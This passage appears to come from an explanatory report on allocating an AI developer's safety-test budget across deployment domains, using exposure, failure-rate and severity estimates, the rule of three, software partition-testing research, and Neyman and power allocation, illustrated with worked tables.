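| Everyday writing | 20% | 20,000,000 | 0.1% | 20,000 | 1 | 20,000 |
| Veterinary dosing | 0.01% | 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 500 | 100,000 |
| Tenancy letters in Hindi | 0.01% | 10,000 | 5% | 500 | 40 | 20,000 |

Veterinary dosing gets one two-thousandth as much traffic as everyday writing but has five times the expected harm. Several formulas can turn such figures into shares of a budget, but all depend on the quality of the three estimates.

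Exposure, or how much a domain is used, is usually the best-known quantity. If a domain appears 100 times in a random sample of a million conversations, chance alone makes the estimate uncertain by about 20% either way. Counting tokens instead of conversations can change the estimate much more. According to Anthropic, conversations about building apps use more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many. Measured in tokens, an app-building conversation would therefore count about 15 times as much as an explanation. AI agents also complicate the count. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, splits one job into many smaller requests, which the company's usage data labels as separate tasks.

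Estimates also depend on when usage is sampled. Tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, so a developer that sampled only in May would give tax advice too little weight. Usage also changes more gradually. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that people start with a narrow set of uses and over time bring the chatbot more sensitive matters, such as health and mental health. Last year's figures may therefore understate current exposure in the domains where mistakes are most serious.

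Before any testing, the failure rate is often the most uncertain of the three. The developer can guess it from similar domains and user complaints, but the plausible range may still be wide, perhaps 0.2% to 10% for veterinary dosing. The rate also depends on who is asking. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude for at least six months were about five percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, or three points when it compared people doing the same task. An AI model judged whether conversations succeeded, and an unsuccessful answer isn't necessarily unsafe. Still, test conversations written by experienced users may make a model look safer than it is for beginners.

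Severity is harder to estimate, because running more test conversations doesn't show how much damage a wrong answer does. A developer can start by asking who will act on the answer, whether anyone is likely to catch an error first, how many people or animals it could hurt, and whether the damage can be undone. An AI model can answer some of these questions for a sample of conversations in each domain.

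Researchers at Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab did something similar with about 250,000 Claude conversations. Anthropic (2026) reports that more than half involved consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. People were most likely to bring such work when they wanted professional guidance, especially legal or financial. They also usually adapted the model's output, which gave them a chance to catch mistakes. If over half of conversations count as consequential, a yes-or-no label can't distinguish a clumsy work email from a fatal dose, so a developer needs several levels. The developer should also allow the answer "nothing notable", since Anthropic warns that a model required to find a problem in every conversation will find one even where none exists.

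Most of the damage happens after the conversations end, so the developer has to estimate it from other sources, such as calls to animal poison helplines, court records, or low, middle and high estimates from several vets. The results may still be rough, like Google DeepMind's estimates for weapons risks. Computing cost is a poor substitute because a short answer about a dose can kill, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks use only about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks. Comparing a dead dog with a lost home also takes a value judgment, which the developer should write down so that others can dispute it.

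A rough severity estimate is sometimes enough to compare domains. Suppose the severity of a dosing error is between 100 and 1,000 points. With a failure rate between 0.2% and 10%, the expected harm from veterinary dosing ranges from 2,000 to 1,000,000, so it could be far below or far above that of everyday writing. If tests show that the failure rate is about 2%, the range narrows to between 20,000 and 200,000. Veterinary dosing then causes at least as much expected harm as everyday writing, even at the lowest severity.

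### Why low use is hard to interpret

A domain may have little traffic because few people need help with it, or because many tried the model, got bad answers and left. Usage data includes only those who stayed. Anthropic acknowledges this survivorship bias in its March report, which compares long-standing users with newer ones but can't include people who signed up a year earlier and have since stopped.

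Suppose two domains each have 10,000 conversations a month. In one, almost everyone who needs the model uses it. In the other, ten times as many people tried it and most gave up. Exposure is the same in both, but the second domain probably has a higher failure rate, and its former users may return when a better model comes out. A developer that doesn't test the second domain because of its low traffic won't know whether the new model is safe for those users.

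The developer can look for this by checking whether people who try a domain once come back less often than people in similar domains. It can also compare usage with outside figures, such as the number of vets in a country. But steady use doesn't prove that a domain is safe, because people don't leave over failures they don't notice. An owner whose cat slowly develops kidney damage from a wrong dose may never connect the damage with the chatbot, and may keep asking it for advice.

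## What a guaranteed minimum of tests per domain can show

A guaranteed minimum protects against bad guesses about risk because even domains that everyone considers harmless get some tests. The amount of protection depends on the number of tests, and 50 tests show less than most people would expect.

### Ignorance and fairness

Suppose a developer ranks its domains by expected harm and tests only the top 500. Tenancy letters in Hindi rank below that because someone guessed that only 0.1% of them are wrong. In fact 30% are wrong, because the model relies on a repealed rent law. The developer never tests these letters, although ten test conversations would find at least one bad letter 97% of the time.

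Software testers have a formal version of this argument. Gutjahr (1999), in *Partition testing vs. random testing*, compared choosing a program's test inputs at random with dividing the inputs into groups and testing each group. Earlier work had treated the failure rate in each group as fixed. Gutjahr treated the rates as uncertain, with the same expected value in every group, and found that testing each group can be up to *k* times as likely to find a fault as random testing, where *k* is the number of groups.

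An extreme case shows where the factor comes from. One of ten domains has almost all the traffic, and each domain has an independent 1% chance of a fault that makes every answer in it wrong. Ten tests drawn at random from the traffic nearly all land in the large domain, where they all give the same result, so they have about a 1% chance of finding a fault. One test in each domain has a 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, chance of finding one.

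The factor of *k* is an upper limit. It depends on having no reason to expect more failures in one domain than in another, and on counting a fault in a tiny domain as equal to one in the largest. A developer with good evidence about its domains has less to gain from treating them alike.

The fairness argument is that people in rare domains rely on the developer's assurance of safety as much as other users do, so the developer owes each group a check. This argument holds even if the risk estimates are right and the same tests would prevent more harm elsewhere.

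The strength of a tester's conclusions about a domain depends on the number of tests there, and hardly at all on how many people use it. Twenty tests are equally weak evidence whether the domain has ten thousand conversations or ten million. A random sample of traffic tests every domain at about the same rate, which some would call fair, but it therefore gives small groups much less assurance. With 100 million conversations and 200,000 tests, that rate is about one test per 500 conversations. A minimum of 50 tests per domain raises it to one per 200 in the rare domains and lowers it to one per 800 in the common ones.

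Most people who use the model for something rare also use it for common things, so they too lose a little when testing moves away from common uses. A guaranteed minimum does little to protect them if it is too small to catch the likely faults.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the model fails with probability *p* in each conversation of a domain, independently of the others. The chance that *n* test conversations all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

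(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If the failure rate were above this limit, *n* tests without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time, so the tester can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. For small *p*, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

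Medical researchers use the same bound. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives it for trials with few patients, where a side effect may not have had a chance to appear. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, regulators require the rule of three for side effects that no trial participant had, and researchers can apply it separately to subgroups, such as one sex or age group. A deployment domain is a similar subgroup.

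| Clean tests per domain | Rules out failure rates above | Tests for 2,000 domains | Share of a 200,000-test budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 40,000 | 20% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 100,000 | 50% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 200,000 | 100% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 600,000 | 3 times |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 5,990,000 | 30 times |

So 50 tests of veterinary dosing without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as 5.8%, or 580 failures in 10,000 conversations. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand in every rare domain would take about 6 million conversations. At the 40 cents each estimated earlier, that would cost $2.4 million. A large AI company could pay that, but writing 6 million realistic conversations and grading them reliably would be harder.

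Public safety tests have the same difficulty even when they aren't divided into domains. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applied the bound to eight sets of harmful prompts. One of them, StrongREJECT, has 313 prompts, so a model that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand prompts would still get a perfect score on it 73% of the time. Seven of the eight sets have at least the 299 prompts needed to rule out a rate of 1%, but even the largest, with 2,100, is too small to rule out a rate of 0.1%.

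After 50 clean tests, the simplest estimate of the failure rate is zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the warning against using this estimate to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The upper limit isn't a good estimate either. A domain with 50 clean tests has an upper limit of 5.8%, while one with five failures in 1,000 tests has a limit of about 1%, even though the first may well be safer. A developer that ranked its domains by upper limit would therefore be ranking them mostly by how few tests each had received. The drug-safety review describes a similar paradox, in which the rule of three makes some side effects that nobody has observed look more frequent than they are.

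The bound also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, that they are independent, and that the grader catches every failure. Each assumption can easily be wrong:

- If an AI grader misses half the failures, 50 clean tests rule out only rates above 11.6%.
- If a developer generates ten conversations from each of five scenarios, and the ten always turn out alike, it really has five tests. Five clean tests rule out only rates above 45%.
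- If experienced staff write the questions, the result may not hold for beginners.

When many domains are tested, some with substantial failure rates will pass every test by chance. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 rare domains each have a failure rate of 5.8%. On average, five of them will pass 50 tests without a failure, and a reader can't tell from the list of clean domains which ones they are. To make every limit hold at once with 95% confidence, the developer can divide the 5% allowance for error by 2,000, but then 50 clean tests rule out only failure rates above 19%.

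The tests show much more about the rare domains as a group than about any one of them. If all 100,000 conversations went well, the average failure rate across the 2,000 domains would be below about 0.003%, by the rule of three. The rate in a single domain could still be nearly 6%. Results from similar domains can sometimes tighten the limit for one domain, if there is good reason to think the model behaves similarly in all of them.

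### How often the tests find a fault

A guaranteed minimum is better for finding bad domains than for certifying good ones. If each test in a domain fails with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* tests is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Under traffic sampling, the number of tests in a rare domain varies around an average of 20, so the chance is about 1 − e^(−20*p*).

| True failure rate | Found by traffic sampling (about 20 tests) | Found by a minimum of 50 |
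|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 63% | 92% |
| 2% | 33% | 64% |
| 1% | 18% | 40% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 5% |

The minimum helps most with faults of intermediate frequency, in the middle of the table. In domains of this size, traffic sampling already finds nearly all gross faults, and neither plan finds many of the faults that appear once in a thousand conversations. For a fault that appears in 2% of conversations, the rate assumed earlier for veterinary dosing, the minimum raises the chance of discovery from a third to nearly two-thirds.

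Suppose 100 of the rare domains have a failure rate of 5%. Traffic sampling would uncover about 63 of them, and the guaranteed minimum would uncover about 92. The minimum puts 60,000 more conversations into rare domains, which costs $24,000, or about $830 per extra discovery. If the failure rate were 0.1%, the same spending would uncover about three extra domains, at roughly $8,000 each. That might still be worthwhile for a domain where one failure can kill someone.

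The advantage is much larger for the smallest domains. A domain with a tenth of the traffic in the example gets about two tests from a random sample. If the model fails there 20% of the time, the sample has only a 33% chance of revealing a failure, while 50 tests would almost always reveal one.

In exchange, results for the common uses become less precise. If these uses consist of 20 domains with 4% of traffic each, the minimum cuts their tests from 8,000 to 5,000 per domain. Tests that found no failures would then rule out failure rates above 0.06% instead of 0.037%. The difference is only about 0.02 percentage points, but each of these domains has 400 times the traffic of a rare one, so it could still matter if failures there are serious.

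### Software testers on partitioned and random tests

Software testers have argued since the 1970s about whether to divide a program's inputs into groups, or "subdomains", and test each group, or to choose test inputs at random. In 1978, Thayer and colleagues recommended random testing for a program's final tests. In 1979, Glenford Myers called it "probably the poorest" method.

*An Evaluation of Random Testing* (Duran and Ntafos, 1984) used simulation to compare running one test in each subdomain of a program with choosing tests at random. The simulated programs had 25 or 50 subdomains. Each subdomain had a 2% chance of failing almost always and otherwise failed less than 5% of the time. Partitioned tests found a failure slightly more often than the same number of random tests, but 32 random tests did as well as 25 partitioned ones. If dividing up the inputs takes much work, a tester could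 therefore do better by running a few more random tests.

This result surprised other researchers. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, repeated the simulation with different failure rates and numbers of subdomains. Random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. They then changed the model so that random inputs seldom reached the subdomains with the most failures. In one version, partition testing found a failure 71% of the time and random testing 48%.

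Another of their experiments, with one "exposed" subdomain and 24 "hidden" ones, closely resembles the choice between common and rare uses. When each hidden subdomain had at least a 1% chance of failing on every input, and the program as a whole seldom failed, partitioned testing was clearly better. When that chance was 0.1%, random testing was significantly better. So the value of a guaranteed minimum depends on how often rare domains are badly broken, which AI developers haven't published.

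Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partitioning helps when it directs tests to places where failures are likely. They were much more sceptical that it justifies confidence in a program that passes. A program that passes one test in each of 100 subdomains has passed only 100 tests, which gives high confidence only that it fails less than about once in 25 uses. They made an exception for catastrophic failures, which may be too infrequent for random tests to find.

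*Analyzing partition testing strategies* (Weyuker and Jeng, 1991) used algebra instead of simulations to show that partitioned testing can be much better or much worse than random testing, depending on whether the subdomains concentrate the failures. Partitioned testing is never worse if all subdomains are the same size and get the same number of tests. Chen and Yu extended this result in 1994 to subdomains of different sizes. They showed that partitioned testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure if each subdomain's share of the tests equals its share of the inputs, a method they called proportional sampling.

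To apply this to a language model, replace the share of inputs with the share of traffic. Let domain *i* have share *w* of the traffic and failure rate *p*, each with its own value for every domain. The chance that *n* tests find nothing is then

- random sample: (sum of *w*(1 − *p*) over all domains)^*n*
- proportional division: (product of (1 − *p*)^*w* over all domains)^*n*

The sum is a weighted arithmetic mean of the success rates, and the product is their weighted geometric mean. A geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, so the proportional division is no more likely than the random sample to miss every failure. In 2000, Chen and Yu proved that any other division does worse than random testing for some arrangement of the failures.

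Suppose a developer has 100 tests to divide between two domains, one with 90% of the traffic and the other with 10%. The model fails in 1% of all conversations, but the developer doesn't know in which domain. If all the failures are in one domain, that domain's failure rate is 10% if it is the small one and 1.1% if it is the large one.

| Division of 100 tests | Finds a failure if all are in the small domain | Finds a failure if all are in the large domain |
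|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 63% | 63% |
| Equal: 50 and 50 | 99.5% | 43% |
| Proportional: 90 in the large, 10 in the small | 65% | 63% |

The equal split is a better choice than the proportional division only if the developer thinks there is more than about a 37% chance that the failures are in the small domain. The proportional division doesn't require a guess about where the failures are, but it gains very little over a random sample.

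In practice, the gains from dividing tests evenly have also been modest. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) describes a trial on published programs with deliberately added errors. The testers divided the inputs into as many equal parts as they had tests and ran one test in each part. This improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average and by 27% at most.

Chen and colleagues also give a method for when exact proportions would require fractions of a test. The tester first runs one test in every subdomain, then gives each further test to the subdomain with the lowest share tested so far. With 200,000 tests, each rare domain in the example would get exactly 20, so the guaranteed first test would not raise its total. The theory therefore supports a minimum of one test per domain, with further tests in proportion to traffic. It doesn't support a flat minimum of 50 for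 a developer that knows nothing about where the failures are.

That is a serious objection to large minimums, but these papers mostly measure the chance of finding at least one failure anywhere, a goal that suits small programs better than AI models. With 200,000 test conversations, a developer whose model fails once in a thousand is almost certain to find some failures. The developer needs to know which domains they are in, and the proportional division can leave most of the faulty rare domains undiscovered. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) also disputes some of the earlier conclusions that partitioned testing is inefficient.

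*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) uses a more practical measure, the failure rate that remains after programmers fix whatever the tests found. Its example is a program with one large fault, which causes failures in 1% of uses, and five small faults, which cause failures in 0.1% each. A tester with good instincts about the small faults has six tests and a 50% chance of finding each of those faults. The tester finds at least one fault 97% of the time, compared with 9% for six random tests drawn from ordinary use. But bringing the total failure rate down to 1% or less requires fixing either the large fault or all five small ones, and the chance of that is 4% for the tester and 6% for the random tests.

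The number of faults a guaranteed minimum finds can be a misleading measure of its value, because a developer could repair dozens of rare domains while a fault in everyday writing continued to affect far more people. However, Frankl and colleagues considered only how often a fault causes failures, not how severe those failures are. They also assumed that a fix removes the fault and adds no new ones, which is less certain with a language model because retraining it to correct one answer can change others.

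### Automated tests and expert hours

A minimum of 50 automated conversations costs about $20 per domain, or $40,000 for all 2,000 rare domains. If an expert takes four hours to write realistic scenarios and a grading rubric for each domain, the preparation takes 8,000 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that costs $800,000, twenty times as much as the conversations. The developer can reuse much of this work, which makes later releases cheaper to test.

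Checking the AI grader also takes human time. Reading 50 conversations from each domain, at one a minute, would take a person about 1,670 hours, close to a year of full-time work. Hamlet and Taylor wrote in 1990 that random testing on a much larger scale was impractical without an automatic way to judge the results. AI graders now provide one for language models.

A minimum of expert red-teaming is far more expensive because the work doesn't scale. *Red-teaming*, a blog post by a practitioner, says that each unit of effort largely yields one unit of impact. With a fixed amount of time, a red team has to choose between breadth and depth even within one harm area. A team that spends the whole exercise on one kind of web attack learns a lot about that attack but nothing about whether the model would help build a phishing site, while a team that tries every kind of attack learns a little about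 each.

Participants in the trials of Anthropic's version 5.2 had up to 16 hours each. One 16-hour session for each of 2,000 rare domains would take 32,000 hours, or about 18 years of full-time work for one person. Matching the 74 hours that Trajectory Labs spent on one model's cybersecurity safeguards would take 148,000 hours, or more than 80 years. Suitable testers are also scarce. A lawyer who knows tenancy law in Lucknow, reads Hindi and is good at misleading a chatbot may be hard to hire at any price.

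The results of the two kinds of minimum also mean different things. An expert chooses questions that look likely to cause trouble, so they aren't a random sample of use, and the zero-failure bound doesn't apply.

But an expert can find a narrow fault much faster. Suppose a model's only failures in veterinary dosing are on questions about giving human painkillers to cats, which make up 2% of conversations, and it always gets them wrong. Fifty random conversations have a 64% chance of including such a question, while a vet would probably ask one in the first few minutes.

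Hamlet and Taylor recommended a similar approach for software, which they called "suspicion testing". They advised testers to concentrate on parts written by the least experienced programmer, parts with a history of failure, and parts that made a designer uneasy. For a language model, an expert could list mistakes that beginners in the field make, or rules that changed recently, and an AI model could then write many variations of each question. Spending an hour on this in each domain would take 2,000 hours, which is a lot but possible for a large developer. These tests should be kept separate from the random ones, because mixing them would make the measured failure rate too high.

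A developer can run a minimum number of automated conversations in every domain, and can use a small first round of them to decide where experts should look. It doesn't have the resources for a full red-teaming exercise in each. Sharing experts between domains reduces the time needed, since one vet can write questions about cats, horses and ferrets. If the 2,000 rare domains belong to 200 professions, eight hours with one expert from each profession takes 1,600 hours in total, slightly less than reading 50 conversations from every domain.

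## Dividing one shared budget by risk

A guaranteed minimum gives a domain where a failure wastes an hour as many tests as one where a failure kills an animal. With a shared budget, the developer can run each test in the domain where one more result would most reduce its uncertainty about the total harm the model does. If it has already tested 5,000 conversations about everyday writing and only 20 about veterinary dosing, another conversation about dosing can change its estimate of that harm a lot, while another about writing would hardly change it.

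A developer with a shared budget can already choose any division it could have fixed in advance, including an equal one. If its risk estimates are sound and it wants to measure total harm, reserving a share for each application either changes nothing or moves tests to places where they reveal less. But its estimates may be wrong, or it may want to know something other than total harm.

### Proportional, equal and Neyman allocation

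Survey statisticians face the same choice when they divide interviews among regions. Proportional allocation assigns tests to each domain in proportion to its traffic, like the software testers' proportional sampling, and equal allocation gives every domain the same number of tests. Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, considers both a domain's traffic and how much results vary within it.

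For a test with two outcomes, the standard deviation is σ = √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the failure rate. It is zero if the model always or never fails, in which case one test shows the rate exactly, and it peaks at 0.5 when half the answers fail.

Suppose a domain has share *w* of traffic, severity *s* and *n* tests. The developer estimates total harm by multiplying each domain's measured failure rate by *w* and *s* and adding up the results. The variance of that estimate is

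*V* = sum over domains of (*w* *s* σ)² / *n*.

One more test in a domain lowers its term by (*w* *s* σ)² / (*n*(*n* + 1)), or roughly (*w* *s* σ)² / *n*². If a test there costs *c*, the gain per dollar is (*w* *s* σ)² / (*c* *n*²). Whenever this gain is larger in one domain than in another, moving money between them improves the estimate, so under the best division it is the same everywhere. Solving for *n* gives Neyman's rule, with severity included in the weight:

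*n* is proportional to *w* *s* σ / √*c*.

A developer can find the best whole-number division by giving each test in turn to the domain where it brings the largest gain. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) point out in *TS-Neyman* that this is the Huntington-Hill method, which the United States uses to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states. Every state starts with one seat, so even this method includes a small guaranteed minimum.

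The table applies the three rules to 1,000 tests of equal cost in three invented domains.

| Domain | Traffic | Failure rate | Severity | Proportional | Equal | Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 0.1% | 1 | 900 | 333 | 473 |
| Y | 9.9% | 1% | 1 | 99 | 333 | 164 |
| Z | 0.1% | 5% | 100 | 1 | 333 | 363 |

The true expected harm is 6.9 points per 1,000 conversations, of which Z causes 5. Under Neyman's rule, the standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) is 1.9 points. Under proportional allocation it is 21.8 points, about three times the true harm, because Z gets only one test, so its estimated harm can only be zero or 100 points. The developer would need about 132,000 tests to match Neyman's precision with proportional allocation.

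Sharing one budget therefore doesn't have to mean neglecting rare domains. Z gets over a third of the tests even though it has only a thousandth of the traffic. Rare domains are neglected when the budget is divided according to traffic alone or when the weight leaves out severity. Without severity, Neyman's rule gives Z only 6 tests.

Equal allocation also does well here, with a standard error of 2.0. About 1,150 equally divided tests would give the same precision as 1,000 divided by Neyman's rule. Most of the improvement over proportional allocation comes from giving Z a substantial number of tests.

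The split depends heavily on severity, which more tests can't establish. If Z's severity is 10 instead of 100, its share falls to 54 tests, and if it is 1,000, its share rises to 851. Experts could easily disagree by that much.

The best split also depends on what each test costs. Suppose a vet has to grade every conversation in Z, which makes a test there 25 times as expensive. With the same money, the developer would run 193 tests in X, 67 in Y and 30 in Z. Z would get far fewer tests than before but take 74% of the money.

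Testers who divide tests unevenly have to weight the results to estimate the overall failure rate. Under Neyman's rule, the 1,000 tests would produce about 20 failures, 18 of them in Z. The unweighted failure rate would be 2%, while the true rate across all traffic is 0.19%. The failures in Z are still useful for repairing the model, and a proportional sample would probably have found none of them.

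### The division depends on the aim

A developer may want to know more than total harm, and other aims lead to very different divisions of the same 1,000 tests.

| Aim | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most precise estimate of total harm | 473 | 164 | 363 |
| Most precise overall failure rate, ignoring severity | 739 | 256 | 6 |
| Same upper limit on every failure rate if all tests are clean | 333 | 333 | 333 |
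| Same standard error on every failure rate, in percentage points | 17 | 170 | 813 |
| Same standard error relative to each failure rate | 894 | 89 | 17 |
| Smallest worst error in any domain's contribution to harm | 586 | 70 | 344 |

"Estimating each domain equally well" could describe the third, fourth or fifth row of the table. An error of one percentage point is tolerable for a failure rate of 5% but makes an estimate of 0.1% useless. A developer that promises equal precision should therefore say which kind it means.

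To limit the error in the worst domain, the developer should move tests to whichever domain has the largest standard error until the standard errors are equal. That makes *n* proportional to the variance, σ², instead of the standard deviation, and gives the fourth row. The last row applies the same reasoning to each domain's contribution to total harm. If the developer cares about harm per conversation, regardless of traffic, almost all the tests go to Z.

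Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, derive one formula that covers many of these aims. They estimate quality scores for a set of AI answers, and a number *r* sets how heavily the largest errors count. Each answer's share of the money is then proportional to

(cost × variance)^(*r*/(*r* + 2)).

Setting *r* = 2 minimises the sum of squared errors and gives Neyman's rule with costs. As *r* grows, the largest error increasingly dominates, and the share approaches cost times variance.

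All these divisions depend on failure rates that the developer doesn't know before testing. A cautious developer can assume the largest possible spread, 0.5, in every domain. Dividing the budget equally then minimizes the largest error in any domain's estimated failure rate. So a developer that knows nothing about failure rates and wants to protect every domain will give each one the same guaranteed number of tests, even if it starts from a shared budget.

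For total harm, the same assumption makes the number of tests proportional to traffic times severity. In the example, this gives 819, 90 and 91 tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. That is higher than the 1.9 points possible when the failure rates are known, but far lower than the 21.8 points from dividing tests by traffic alone.

### Power allocation

National statistics agencies often need good figures for the whole country and usable ones for each province. Michael Bankier of Statistics Canada published a compromise in 1988, called power allocation. It makes the sample in each area proportional to

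(size)^*q* × (standard deviation / mean),

where *q* is between 0 and 1. For AI tests, size can be a domain's expected harm and the mean its failure rate. Setting *q* to 1 then gives Neyman's rule, and lower values reduce the advantage of domains with a large total.

A simpler version uses only traffic raised to the power *q*. It gives proportional allocation at *q* = 1 and equal allocation at *q* = 0. With *q* = ½, the square root, the three domains get 733, 243 and 24 tests, and the standard error for total harm is 4.6 points.

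In the earlier example with 200,000 tests, 2,000 rare domains and 20 common ones, the square root would give each rare domain 83 tests and each common one 1,667. With *q* = ¾, they would get 53 and about 4,720, almost the same as under a guaranteed minimum of 50.

The two plans differ when domains are smaller or when someone changes how domains are divided. A domain with a tenth of the usual traffic for a rare domain gets 50 tests under the minimum but only 9 under the power rule. A team that splits its domain into ten equal parts multiplies its tests by ten under the minimum, but by only about 1.8 under the power rule. The power rule is therefore harder to exploit, but it doesn't guarantee any domain a particular number of tests.

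### What a minimum costs in precision

A developer can also add a minimum to Neyman's rule. It first divides the tests by Neyman's rule and raises every domain below the minimum to that level. It then divides the remaining tests among the other domains by the same rule, and repeats the process if any of them now fall below the minimum.

The loss of precision from a guaranteed minimum depends on how often and how severely the model fails in the rare domains. If every domain in the example has the same failure rate and severity, Neyman's rule allocates tests in proportion to traffic, and each rare domain gets 20. Raising that to 50 increases the standard error for total harm by 17%, the same increase as running 53,000 fewer of the 200,000 tests. But if the model fails in 2% of rare conversations and 0.1% of common ones, Neyman's rule already gives each rare domain about 53 tests, so a minimum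 of 50 doesn't reduce precision.

A mixture of severities is more realistic. Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 rare domains have a severity of 100, all other domains have a severity of 1, and the failure rate is 0.1% in every domain. Neyman's rule gives 671 tests to each severe domain, 2,685 to each common one and about 7 to each of the other 1,800 rare ones.

| Minimum per domain | Tests used in the 1,800 mild domains | Increase in standard error | Equivalent loss of tests |
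|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18,000 | 0.5% | 2,100 |
| 20 | 36,000 | 5% | 17,700 |
| 50 | 90,000 | 27% | 76,000 |

Raising the minimum takes tests away from the severe domains, and this loss grows much faster than the minimum. A minimum of 10 takes away very few, while a minimum of 50 cuts the tests in each severe domain from 671 to 393. Even then, the estimate of total harm would be nearly four times as precise as one from a random sample of traffic.

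In return, the minimum protects against bad estimates of failure rates. Suppose the developer in the three-domain example wrongly believes that Z fails in 0.01% of conversations instead of 5%. Neyman's rule then gives Z 25 tests, and the actual standard error is 4.5 points. A minimum of 100 tests reduces it to 2.5 points.

Morikawa and colleagues, whose paper aims to improve Neyman's rule, still recommend combining it with minimum quotas. They warn that optimising a single average can leave small groups with little testing even when those groups matter for safety or fairness. But a quota chosen because it requires few tests may do little for the people in each domain, since ten tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above 26%.

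### Gains in AI evaluation so far

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 apply these rules to language models. Most divide exam questions, comments or AI answers into a few groups, so they are direct evidence about the statistics but only indirect evidence about thousands of deployment domains.

The clearest comparison is in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which estimates a model's score on MMLU-Redux, a set of 3,000 academic questions, by marking only some of the model's answers. A smaller model first answered every question ten times. The researchers sorted the questions into five groups by how much these answers disagreed, and also used the agreement among them to estimate the spread in each group.

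Compared with choosing answers to mark at random, equal and proportional allocation both reduced the squared error by about 9%. The square-root rule, which needs only the size of each group, reduced it by 14%. Neyman's rule reduced it by 16% with estimated spreads and 17% with the true spreads. Across four sets of questions, the method needed 23% fewer marked answers on average for the same precision.

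*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) used an AI judge's scores to decide where human labels should go. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences between AI answers, this cut the squared error by 3% with one judge and 7% with another, compared with proportional allocation. The paper also explains how the method can make estimates worse, depending on the material and the judge.

These gains are much smaller than in the three-domain example, where Neyman's rule reduces the squared error by more than 99%. The gain is larger there because Z's failures are more severe than those in the other domains. If they were no more severe, Neyman's rule would improve on proportional allocation by 23%, which is similar to the published results. Papers that count every error equally therefore probably understate how much a developer could gain by accounting for severity, provided its severity figures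 are roughly right.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, by Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), is the closest of these studies to ordinary safety testing. They estimated how often a model gives unsafe answers, using a few human labels and many labels from an AI judge. They sorted the answers into three groups by the judge's confidence, then allocated the human labels in proportion to each group's size times its estimated spread, with a minimum number for each group. The squared error was up to about 30% lower than with the best alternative. Most of that gain probably came from how they corrected the judge's mistakes, because allocating labels by group size alone gave only slightly higher variance.

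A developer with several AI judges also has to decide which to pay for. Lee and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the best choice for each answer is the judge with the lowest product of cost and variance. A judge that costs $3 and has a variance of 1 is therefore better than one that costs $1 and has a variance of 4. Their method gave smaller errors than using all judges equally, both on artificial data and on real ratings, although every judge cost the same in the test on real ratings.

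They also assume that each judge is right on average, which is a dangerous assumption in rare domains. A cheap judge that passes every ferret dose, whether the dose is right or wrong, has zero variance, so by this rule it looks like the best judge available.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, correct a cheap judge's scores using a small set of labels from a judge that costs 16 times as much. They compared five AI systems on 4,961 prompts. With expensive labels for 5% of the material, they ranked 99% of pairs of systems correctly at a fourteenth of the cost. They give a square-root law for splitting the money between cheap and expensive labels. At the 5% level, about 90% of the remaining uncertainty came from the correction, so the best first step toward a more precise score was to buy additional expensive labels.

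Their correction failed on a system they had deliberately made unhelpful, so they recommend checking the correction with a small, expensive sample in every new setting, such as a different group of users or kind of task. A developer with 2,000 rare domains that followed this advice would guarantee each domain a minimum number of expert labels, even if it divided the cheap tests entirely by risk.

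### When the first tests find no failures

Neyman's rule requires the spread in each domain, which the developer can't know in advance. The usual solution is to run a small pilot in every domain, estimate the spreads, and then divide the remaining tests accordingly. Lee and colleagues divide their judging budget this way.

This works badly when failures are rare. If a pilot finds no failures in a domain, the estimated failure rate and spread are both zero, so the rule assigns that domain no further tests. With a pilot of 20 tests in each of the three domains, the chance of seeing no failures is 98% in X, 82% in Y and 36% in Z. So more than a third of the time, the developer would stop testing Z, which causes nearly three-quarters of the harm, estimate its harm at zero, and report too small a margin of error. If the pilot found no failures in any domain, which happens 29% of the time, the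 rule could not divide the remaining tests.

A chance failure causes the opposite mistake. If one of the 20 tests in X fails, the estimated rate there is 5%, fifty times the true rate. The developer would then put about 86% of the remaining tests into X, even if it knew the other two spreads exactly.

Morikawa and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on a large set of online comments. They divided the comments into five groups by a classifier's confidence, then estimated how often it mislabelled comments. The table gives each method's squared error divided by that of Neyman's rule with the true spreads, so 1 is ideal.

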